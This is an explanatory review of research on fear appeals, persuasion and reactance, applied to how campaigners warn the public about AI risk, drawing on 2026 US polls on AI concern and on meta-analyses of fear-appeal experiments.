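# Communicating AI risk to the public without fear appeals: the research on persuasion, autonomy and backlash

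## What a fear appeal is, and what the public already thinks about AI

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by stressing the harm that will follow if the audience ignores its advice. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health messages. People who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) also have to decide how frightening to be, whichever danger they discuss. Some discuss present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or that experts widely expect soon, such as job loss, fraud or harm to children. Others discuss existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity.

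Here are two invented warnings about the same danger, that people lose control of an advanced AI system. A campaigner might write:

> AI companies are building machines that nobody knows how to control. When one of them gets loose there will be no second chance, not for you and not for your children. Call your senator today, before it is too late.

Or the campaigner might write:

> AI companies are building systems that can act on their own for days, and researchers have no reliable way to check what these systems will do outside the laboratory. Some researchers think a failure could kill everyone, while others think that very unlikely. A Senate bill would require independent testing before release, and your senator's office takes calls about it.

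Both messages mention death and end by asking for a telephone call. In the "no second chance" message, the reason given for calling is that the reader's children may otherwise die. The message makes the threat personal, leaves out the disagreement among researchers and sets a deadline. It also doesn't say what a call would achieve, which is a serious gap according to the main theories of fear appeals. They hold that fear moves people to follow advice only if they think the advice will work. The calmer message also includes the worst outcome, and some readers may find it scarier because it explains the problem, but everything in it is useful even to a reader who feels no fear.

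A fear appeal is a message written to frighten people, so frightening content alone does not make a message a fear appeal. A doctor who tells a patient about a tumour will probably cause fear, but would prefer not to. Because the definition depends on the writer's purpose, the wording alone does not always show whether a message is a fear appeal, and many writers want both to inform and to alarm. Accuracy is a separate question, since a message can be accurate or misleading whether or not it is meant to frighten. Experimenters mostly avoid the question of purpose by writing two versions of a message, stressing the harm more heavily in one, and checking that its readers report more fear.

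### What a warning is for, and how to measure whether it worked

A warning can have several aims, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving another. The writer may want people to understand something new, such as why testing an AI system is hard. The writer may also want them to be more concerned, to support a particular law, or to act by telephoning, voting, joining a group or giving money. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that AI will take jobs, including his own. A more frightening message would do little for him, because he is already concerned and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

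Researchers usually report the result of a message experiment as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 24. Those who read a warning average 57, and a control group that read something unrelated averages 50. The 7-point difference, divided by 24, gives d = 0.29. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 61% of the people who read the warning score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Psychologists usually call an effect of this size small. It would be hard to notice in any one reader but could matter across an electorate. A value of d applies only to the outcome measured, so the effect on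 support for a law, and especially on actions such as telephone calls, would have to be measured separately.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and AI

How risky a hazard seems to the public depends only loosely on how many people it kills. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as whether people take the risk by choice and how well science understands it. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Hazards score high on dread when people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they hurt, and high on unfamiliarity when they are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

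Experts' judgements of overall risk followed expected yearly deaths fairly closely. Lay people's judgements depended mostly on how much they dreaded a hazard, and less on how unfamiliar it was. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

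Slovic's hazards did not include today's AI, so we can only infer where it falls on the two dimensions. Loss of control over AI has nearly every feature of a dreaded hazard, since it would be catastrophic, nobody exposed to it chose it, and the lack of control is itself the danger. In the poll behind the Los Angeles Times story, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Neither experts nor the public have a record of yearly deaths from such an event on which to base their judgement. Even a plain description of the danger therefore evokes a good deal of dread.

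It is harder to say how unfamiliar AI is, because chatbots are now ordinary and the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. The evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people less afraid of it. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026 and was covered by the Greek outlet Gazzetta.gr in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Among people who use AI at least weekly, 46% were afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never use it. This does not show that use reduces fear, since people who fear AI may also avoid it. However, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, which the polling firm Gallup calls the "Paradox of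 the Worried West". Those countries also differ in many other ways, but the comparison still counts against the hope that worry will fade as people get used to AI.

### How worried Americans were in late 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI with random samples, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The margins vary widely: 52% negative to 9% positive in Pew's survey, 55% to 34% in a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, and 57% to 42% in Ipsos's October survey for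 ABC News and the Washington Post.

Pollsters have also asked whether AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total of 73%. The news outlet Politico and the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down that figure: 17% thought it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

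Two further polls used stricter wording. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers an October survey of 2,545 adults, 33% of whom saw a high risk of human extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom said extinction because of AI was likely. That poll was conducted in late May and early June, before the public warnings of September.

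| Source | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Blaze (Politico/Public First) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned | 38% |
| The Blaze (Politico/Public First) | A significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
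| ABC News | High risk of extinction | 33% |
| Jain | Extinction likely | 27% |

Estimates of the share of Americans who worry about extinction by AI range from 27% to 73%, mostly because of where the line is drawn between worried and not worried. Politico's poll shows this best because both of its figures come from the same answers to one question. The share is 63% if people who said "moderate" are included and 37% if they are not. Across all four pollsters, the stronger answers lie between 27% and 38%. These results suggest that about a third of Americans take the prospect of extinction by AI seriously, and roughly another third accept that it could happen.

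People also fear other harms from AI more than extinction. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

### How the wording moves the figures

Poll results change a great deal when people can choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac reported no middle answer when it asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. Gallup and Bentley University offered one, and nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor, while 9% said it does more good, as Roser notes. The negative share is about 15 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll and the positive share 25 points lower, so the middle answer seems to attract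 more people with mildly favourable views than with mildly unfavourable ones. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac telephoned people and asked about their own lives, while Gallup used a web survey.

A "not sure" option works in a similar way. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions the share choosing it reaches the high teens or low twenties. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% chose it in February 2026 when asked about the pace of AI. In the same poll, 63% said "too quickly", almost exactly the share the Associated Press and NORC found in October. "About right" was 8 points lower than in their poll and "too slowly" was 6 points lower, so the belief that AI is moving too fast seems firmer than the opposing views.

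Poll results also depend on who answers. Roser left out polls from online panels that anyone can join, citing one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Some polls on AI contradict one another. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported a July survey by the firm HarrisX in which 56% of voters were favourable and 36% unfavourable. An NBC poll of registered voters, covered by Gizmodo, found 26% positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. The neutral option can explain part of that gap, but it is unlikely to explain why the negative share was ten points higher in the NBC poll.

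Trends within a single pollster's series are more reliable. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. A campaigner in late 2026 is therefore talking to people who have been uneasy for years. Worry about extinction also dates back to at least July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov poll from that month in which three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

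### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, while salience is how high they rank it among the problems they think important. Concern about AI is much higher than its salience. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, did not rank AI that high.

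The salience of AI also depends on the format of the question. AI scores higher when voters rate each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% called it very important to their vote. AI still ranked eleventh of 16 issues, well behind the economy at 84%. Democratic voters (54%) were much more likely than Republican voters (34%) to call it very important. In the Chapman survey, by contrast, harm from AI to the political process was the third most common fear on the list.

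Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which may be true of some. Others may think the danger is decades away, see nothing they could do about it, like Theusch, or doubt that any politician would help (in the ABC News poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI). Some may never have considered the matter until an interviewer raised it, and so answered without much thought. The polls don't distinguish between these groups, and each would need a different message.

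A rough calculation shows how far a warning could move either measure. Assume that the strength of feeling behind each answer follows a bell curve, and that a message shifts everyone's feeling by d = 0.29. Quinnipiac's 73% would become about 82%, and Jain's 6% would become about 10%. The estimate for salience is on the high side, because voters can list only two top issues, so AI can make the list only by displacing the cost of living, healthcare or something else they already care about.

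## How fear persuades, and what trials of fear appeals have found

### From fear as a drive to two parallel responses

The earliest theory of fear appeals treated fear as a drive, like hunger. A frightening message makes people tense, they look for relief, and they take up the message's advice if it brings that relief. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which high-school students heard lectures about tooth decay that differed in how frightening they were. But the students who heard the mildest lecture followed the advice most. Janis and Feshbach attributed this to defensive avoidance, in which a very frightened person finds relief by ignoring, forgetting or belittling the message. If they were right, persuasion rises with fear up to some point and falls beyond it.

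Howard Leventhal, who tested frightening messages about tetanus, proposed in 1970 that people respond to such messages in two ways at once. They try to control the danger by working out what would protect them, and they try to control their fear by calming themselves down. These responses can operate independently, so someone may book a vaccination without feeling much fear, or feel better after changing the subject while remaining just as exposed. The theory explained how the same message could succeed with some people and fail with others, but it did not predict which response would be stronger.

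Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, describes how people respond to the danger itself. In the revised version, people want to protect themselves when they believe that the harm is serious, that it is likely to reach them, that the recommended action would reduce it (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People can make all of these judgements without feeling afraid.

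In 1992 Kim Witte combined Rogers's four beliefs with Leventhal's two responses in the extended parallel process model. In the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, Worthington calls it the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today.

### One warning in four versions

In Witte's model, a reader first appraises the threat, asking how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. A reader who sees little threat stops there. Worthington gives the example of a poster about falls on icy pavements, which a student in Florida can believe completely and still ignore. A student in Alaska who feels threatened goes on to appraise efficacy, asking whether ice cleats prevent falls and whether they can afford a pair. If both answers are yes, the student tries to control the danger and probably accepts the advice. If either answer is no, the student tries to control the fear instead.

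Here is an invented warning about fraud with AI-generated voices, in four versions:

| Threat | Efficacy | Warning | Response the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Criminals can copy your daughter's voice from a short video and ring you in tears, begging for money. Families have lost their savings in one call. If you get such a call, hang up and ring her on the number you already have. It takes a minute, and it exposes the fraud. | Controlling the danger: the reader plans to ring back |
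| High | Low | Criminals can copy your daughter's voice from a short video and ring you in tears, begging for money. Families have lost their savings in one call. The copies are now so good that you may have no way to tell. | Controlling the fear: the reader avoids the subject, or decides that the story is exaggerated |
| Low | High | Criminals sometimes copy voices with AI, but such calls are rare and the sums are small. If you get one, hang up and ring the person on the number you already have. It takes a minute, and it exposes the fraud. | Little response |
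| Low | Low | Criminals sometimes copy voices with AI, but such calls are rare and the sums are small. You may have no way to tell. | Little response |

The two high-threat warnings open with the same sentences, and whether the fear helps depends only on how they end. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper that still uses Witte's model, responses aimed at controlling fear include avoidance, rejection, minimisation and reactance, which is the urge to restore a freedom one feels is under attack.

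"High" and "low" in the model describe the reader's beliefs, which a message can only try to change. For example, a mother whose daughter never answers her phone will doubt the advice, however confidently it is worded. When a message contains no efficacy information, people rely on experience and existing beliefs. People who accept the advice may still not follow it. Worthington notes that acceptance predicts behaviour better when the advice is specific and when the person's view of the danger stays steady from day to day.

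Researchers who accept the model still disagree about what happens when a message conveys high threat but low efficacy. Some expect it to leave people less willing to act than if they had never seen it, while others expect only that it will work less well. Experiments can in principle settle the question, which matters a great deal to anyone writing about dangers that have no easy remedy.

### What the meta-analyses found

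*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the results of many experiments and found that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones. Strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour most, and strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, as Witte's model predicts.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), assembled a much larger collection of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Every experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. That figure combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum's doctoral dissertation, also called *Appealing to Fear* (2015), reports them separately for the same data: 0.23 for attitudes,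 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. The behaviour estimate comes from 70 samples and is less precise (0.13 to 0.42), but it gives no sign that fear changes only what people say.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement and 0.21 when they did not. The effect was also 0.43 for advice to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for advice to do something repeatedly, such as exercising. Messages that stressed both the severity of the harm and the audience's susceptibility to it had an effect of 0.39. Women seemed to respond somewhat more than men.

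They also tested Janis and Feshbach's idea that too much fear is worse than a moderate amount. An experiment with only two levels of fear can't test this, because one researcher's "high" may be another's "moderate", so they used the 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels. The most frightening messages did about as well as the middle ones (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). Fear seems to stop helping at some point, although the interval is wide enough that a modest gain or loss is possible. A curved relation between fear and persuasion may still appear within individuals. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites recent studies that found one when they followed fear within the same person instead of comparing groups.

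Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no type of message, advice or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. Of the 248 samples, 12 showed a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. Nine of these were among the 154 samples without efficacy statements and three among the 94 with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is strong evidence against the prediction that fear without efficacy generally backfires.

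Fear appeals may still backfire in some cases, since their effects varied widely between samples. One paper on signing up for stress-management training contributed effects from −1.09 to 2.12, in groups of about 40 or 50 people, and Janis and Feshbach's own 1954 results are among the negative ones (−0.68 among anxious people). Sampling error can't explain about 85% of the variation between samples. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the true effects a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. If they follow a bell curve around 0.29, the true effect was below zero in about a quarter of the samples. Nobody has found what those cases have in common, so a campaigner can identify them in advance only by testing the message.

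The average effect is also easy to exaggerate. PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* quotes Dolores Albarracín, one of the paper's authors, as saying that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", though she adds that the effect is small and no panacea. By the conversion formula the paper uses, d = 0.29 multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7. If 20 people in 100 would have changed anyway, about 30 would change after the message, which is a worthwhile gain but less than double.

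### Which kind of efficacy matters

In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that tested all four combinations of high and low threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They advise using threatening messages only when a pilot study has shown that the programme raises efficacy.

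That result shows no measurable effect from frightening people without offering a remedy, or from offering a remedy without a threat. The second finding supports the use of frightening messages. However, raising efficacy among people who already felt threatened had more than twice the effect of raising threat among people who already felt able to act.

Bigsby and Albarracín asked whether response efficacy and self-efficacy are both necessary. They gathered 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counted only intentions and behaviour, and recorded whether each message affirmed, denied or left out each kind of efficacy. The overall effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it left this out. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). In a smaller set of 19 comparisons,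 experimenters had varied the efficacy information in a frightening message. Adding response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.73 and adding both kinds had an effect of 0.81, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The finding that self-efficacy information adds nothing is less certain than it looks, because only one of the 84 manuscripts that Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy. That manuscript was a 1987 experiment on exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, and its results, as tabulated in the analysis, fit no theory well. The threat raised women's intentions to exercise most when the message offered no efficacy information (d = 1.42), and had almost no effect when the message offered only self-efficacy information (d = −0.11). Each estimate is based on 40 people.

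A 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, as summarised by Bigsby and Albarracín, points the other way. It covered programmes that raised people's sense of risk, not all of them fear appeals. Programmes that also raised perceived response efficacy had an effect 0.38 larger than those that did not, in eight comparisons. For programmes that raised both kinds of perceived efficacy, the advantage was 0.98, in seven comparisons. Sheeran's team looked at whether people's confidence rose, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what the message contained. Both results could be right if it is easy to persuade readers that a vaccine works but hard to raise their confidence in themselves by writing "you can do it".

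| Review | What it admitted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Fear-appeal experiments, with messages grouped by strength of fear and efficacy | Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most |
| Peters and colleagues | Six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour | Threat worked only with high efficacy (0.31) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples; attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 0.29 overall; 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
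| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons; intentions or behaviour | 0.31 overall; response-efficacy information helped, self-efficacy information did not |

### Why the reviews disagree

The findings conflict most sharply on messages with little or no efficacy, where Peters and colleagues found no effect of threat and Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small one. Much of the conflict comes from what each team meant by low efficacy. Tannenbaum's team classified messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, but readers may already know, for example, that vaccines prevent disease. In the experiments that Peters's team accepted, the researchers set efficacy itself high or low. Fear may therefore help even when the message doesn't state a remedy, provided the audience already believes in one, and may fail otherwise. Peters's team also had only six studies, too few to tell a small effect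 from no effect.

The strict rules do avoid a problem with Tannenbaum's collection. Most of its experiments did not vary efficacy, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 comes largely from comparing different studies on different topics, and the messages with efficacy statements may have been better written. Experiments that vary both threat and efficacy don't have this problem. Neither do the 19 comparisons in which experimenters added efficacy information to a frightening message, and their effects were in the same direction as Peters's result.

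The dissertation's estimates of how much fear appeals change intentions and behaviour are close, although critics often say that fear appeals change only intentions. The behaviours were mostly modest, though, and in many of the experiments the researchers measured them on the same day.

The comparison groups are a bigger problem for someone choosing between two ways to write a warning. When an experiment had several, Tannenbaum and colleagues wanted the largest contrast in fear, so they chose a group that received no message over one that read a neutral message, and a group that read a neutral message over one that read a mildly frightening one. Part of the 0.29 may therefore come from learning about the danger at all. A campaigner has usually already decided to say something and wants to know how frightening to make it. The comparison between high and moderate fear is closer to that question,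 and it showed no difference.

Publication bias could inflate all these averages, since journals are more likely to accept experiments that worked. Only 9% of the articles in Tannenbaum's collection were unpublished. A standard test, which checks whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, found no sign of bias. Bigsby and Albarracín ran several tests, one of which gave some sign of bias, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only from 0.25 to 0.24. (The 0.25 is lower than their headline 0.31 because it comes from a different statistical model.) Such tests can miss bias when results vary as widely as these do. The two collections also overlap heavily and share an author, so their similar averages are not independent findings. Bigsby and Albarracín attributed only 23% of the variation between results to real differences, whereas the earlier paper attributed 85%. If the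 lower figure is nearer the truth, far fewer than a quarter of fear appeals have a negative effect.

Only 71 of the 248 samples in these experiments measured how afraid people felt. In those 71, the frightening messages raised fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00). A large increase in fear therefore went with a small change in attitudes and behavior. These data don't show whether that change came from fear, disgust, anger or the information in the messages.

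### Do defensive reactions stop people from acting?

Witte's model treats danger control and fear control as competing responses, so people who deny or belittle a warning should be less likely to follow it. The evidence for this is mixed. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, review several findings that people can resist a warning and still be influenced by it. In one four-country study, smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. In another experiment, a very frightening message made people think worse of a risky habit but also made them more defensive.

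Moussaoui and colleagues then ran their own experiment with an online health course from the Red Cross. They recruited people in Mexico and Chile who had at least one unhealthy habit and analysed the answers of 230. One group watched only frightening videos about the diseases their habits cause. The other two also received practical advice, such as tips on portion sizes and exercise instructions, either before or after the videos. The three groups did not differ in how strongly they intended to change. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The advice may also have told participants little that was new, since most adults already know that exercise is good for them.

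Among all participants, those who felt more able to protect themselves intended to change more, and those who tried not to think about the diseases intended to change less. These are correlations, so the causation could run in either direction. They suggest that avoiding thoughts about a threat is a worse sign than arguing against the warning. Moussaoui and colleagues also quote a 1984 conclusion, since repeated by one of its authors, that "none of the fear appeal explanations are consistent with the available evidence". Witte's model is still a useful checklist for writing a warning, but its account of what happens in a frightened reader's mind is much less certain.

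### The dispute of 2018

These disagreements intensified in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues, three of whom had written the 2013 meta-analysis, published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*. They concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, and complained that health psychologists go on promoting them. Seven commentaries followed in the same journal.

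Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, sets out the critics' main argument, which is that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people who doubt their ability to change, and that smokers doubt their ability to quit. If so, frightening pictures on cigarette packets, the main practical issue in the dispute, would be a poor way to reach smokers. White and Albarracín (2018) replied that fear appeals do change behavior in laboratory experiments, in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*.

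The defenders of fear appeals have the stronger case on the general question of whether such appeals work. An average effect of 0.27 on behaviour across 70 samples is hard to reconcile with the view that there is no good evidence for them. Kok and colleagues' narrower claim, about people low in efficacy, is stronger, and their critics largely shared it by the end of the exchange. Both sides agreed that frightening such people has a small effect at best unless something also raises their efficacy. They still disagreed about whether frightening them without raising efficacy has no effect or does harm.

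Kok's side also argued that a cigarette packet has room for only one message, so a warning that works better than a blank packet may still work less well than another message, such as advice on how to quit. No average effect can settle that question. Campaigners about AI face the same choice whenever they have thirty seconds on television or one conversation with a legislator's aide.

### Whether mentioning death makes people reject a message

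Warnings about extinction inevitably bring up death, which terror management theory suggests can make a message less persuasive. According to this theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond in two stages. At first they push the thought away, for instance by disputing the message. Later they defend themselves indirectly by pursuing long-term goals and whatever gives them self-esteem. Mentioning death should therefore weaken a message at first and strengthen it later. It should also help when the advice would raise self-esteem, as dieting may, and hurt when the advice would take away a source of it, such as a suntan or a reputation for fast driving.

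Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these predictions on their collection, in which 89 of the 248 samples had seen the word "death". The table shows the effects for advice that bears on self-esteem:

| Following the advice would | Effect when the message mentions death | Effect when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise self-esteem | 0.39 (15 samples) | 0.22 (23 samples) |
| Cost self-esteem | −0.11 (18 samples) | 0.48 (6 samples) |

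The differences are in the direction terror management theory predicts, but Tannenbaum and colleagues judged the theory unsupported because the confidence intervals overlap. This is a demanding test, since two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. A rough direct comparison of −0.11 with 0.48 comes out close to the usual threshold for significance. They also report that a regression analysis supported their conclusion. In an analysis of the same data for a dissertation, Tannenbaum reached the opposite conclusion, using a statistical method that assumes all the experiments share one true effect. That assumption fits such varied results poorly, so the published conclusion is safer, but these results don't refute the theory.

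When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not. When they measured it more than two weeks later, the death messages had an effect of 0.35. Mentioning death may well weaken a message at first, but even the same-day effect was positive, so it did not make people reject the message on average. Messages that mention death also cover different topics from the rest, which could explain the gap without terror management theory.

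For most audiences, following the advice that goes with a warning about extinction, such as telephoning a senator, doesn't threaten self-esteem. The exceptions are people who build AI systems or whose standing at work depends on their skill with them, so the −0.11 is the more relevant figure for them.

### What changes when the danger is AI

In most of these experiments, the advice protects the person who follows it. A vaccinated person is safer even if nobody else gets vaccinated. The warning about cloned voices works the same way, and Witte's model applies to it without much adjustment. But when the danger is loss of control over AI, calling a senator protects the caller only if many others also call, the law passes and it works. The reader needs some collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can reduce a danger none of them could avert alone. Doctors can also point to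 trials showing that a vaccine prevents disease, while nobody has comparable evidence that a given law would keep advanced AI under control.

For this reason, the sentence explaining that the advice works, which is the most valuable in a fear appeal, is also the hardest to write honestly. A campaigner could write that legislators' offices count calls, or that a similar bill failed by only a few votes, if those things are true. The campaigner could not honestly promise that calling a legislator will keep anyone's children safe.

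Few studies have tested fear appeals about dangers that people can only tackle together, and the results are not encouraging. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health. The effect was 0.06 in their 11 comparisons on the environment, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined environmental and social topics and found an effect of 0.24 in 13 samples, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45.

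The people in the experiments also differ from an electorate. In Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, participants averaged 23 years old, two-thirds were female, and more than half of the samples were university students. The effect was 0.34 among students and 0.14 in samples of the general population. Tannenbaum and colleagues do not treat this difference as reliable, again because the intervals overlap, but the lower number is the safer one to plan on for a campaign aimed at the general public. An effect of d = 0.14 would raise the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival from 73% to about 77%, instead of the 82% that d = 0.29 would give.

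COVID-19 vaccination, like AI, became a public controversy. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 experiments on vaccine messages, most of them published since 2020. Of the 38 that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear significantly raised them, and four found a negligible or negative effect. Fear significantly raised intentions in 10 of 21 experiments on COVID-19 vaccines and two-thirds of those on other vaccines, though that gap could be due to chance. The rate was 35% in Western countries and 82% elsewhere, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Counting significant results understates the evidence that fear works, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. Many of the experiments also compared a warning about the harm of staying unvaccinated with a message about the benefits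 of vaccination, which is a harder test than a comparison with no message. Few measured whether anyone got vaccinated.

Another difference is that many people are already worried about AI. If additional fear stops helping beyond a moderate level, a more frightening message will have little effect on someone who already thinks extinction is likely. If that person also thinks nothing can be done, they perceive high threat and low efficacy. The experiments that varied both factors suggest that a credible remedy would influence them more than another alarming fact.

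Other results are more favourable to frightening warnings. Fear appeals work about twice as well for single acts as for lasting habits, and much of what campaigners ask for, such as a telephone call, a signature or a vote, is a single act. Fear appeals may also be more persuasive about dangers on which people have not yet formed a view. In a 1974 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer gave young people more and less frightening messages about drugs. For marijuana, the frightening version had no effect on non-users' intentions and a slightly negative effect on users'. For a fictional drug, the effect was 1.66, one of the largest in the collection. Most Americans have already heard that AI might take jobs or destroy humanity, so a frightening message may have more effect when it concerns an AI danger that is new to its audience.

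## Why pressure provokes resistance, and what respecting choice does

People resist warnings partly out of fear and partly because they dislike being told what to do. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm used the term reactance for the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is taking away. The marijuana users in Smart and Fejer's 1974 experiment, whose intentions moved slightly the wrong way after a frightening message, may have felt it, but researchers then had no good way to measure it. Writers warning about AI may provoke the same response whenever they tell readers what to think or what to stop using.

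### From a freedom to its restoration

Brehm's theory describes four steps. A person believes they are free to do, feel or think something. Something then makes that freedom harder to exercise. The person becomes motivated to get it back, which is called reactance, and then tries to do so. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, adds that people don't react to the loss of a freedom they never thought they had, and that they react more strongly the more they value the freedom.

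People can value some freedoms much more than others, even within one issue. *When Visual Communication Backfires* cites Swiss figures in which 81% of people said they would pay more for local and seasonal food, but only 40% would give up their car. If Brehm is right, an order to stop driving should arouse far more reactance in Switzerland than an order to buy local food.

Suppose an illustrator who uses an AI image generator every day reads that she must stop. She can restore her freedom directly by using it more, which would be a backfire in the strict sense because her behavior would change in the opposite direction to the one the writer intended. She can also restore it indirectly by growing fonder of the tool, enjoying watching other people use it, deciding that the danger is imaginary or concluding that the writer is foolish. A study that measured only how often people used the tool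 would miss these indirect responses.

### How researchers measure reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, so they could blame any failed message on reactance, and no result could prove them wrong.

In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four accounts of what reactance consists of: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, or a mixture of the two that researchers can't separate. In their experiments on flossing and student drinking, the mixture fitted the data best, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, also favoured the mixture.

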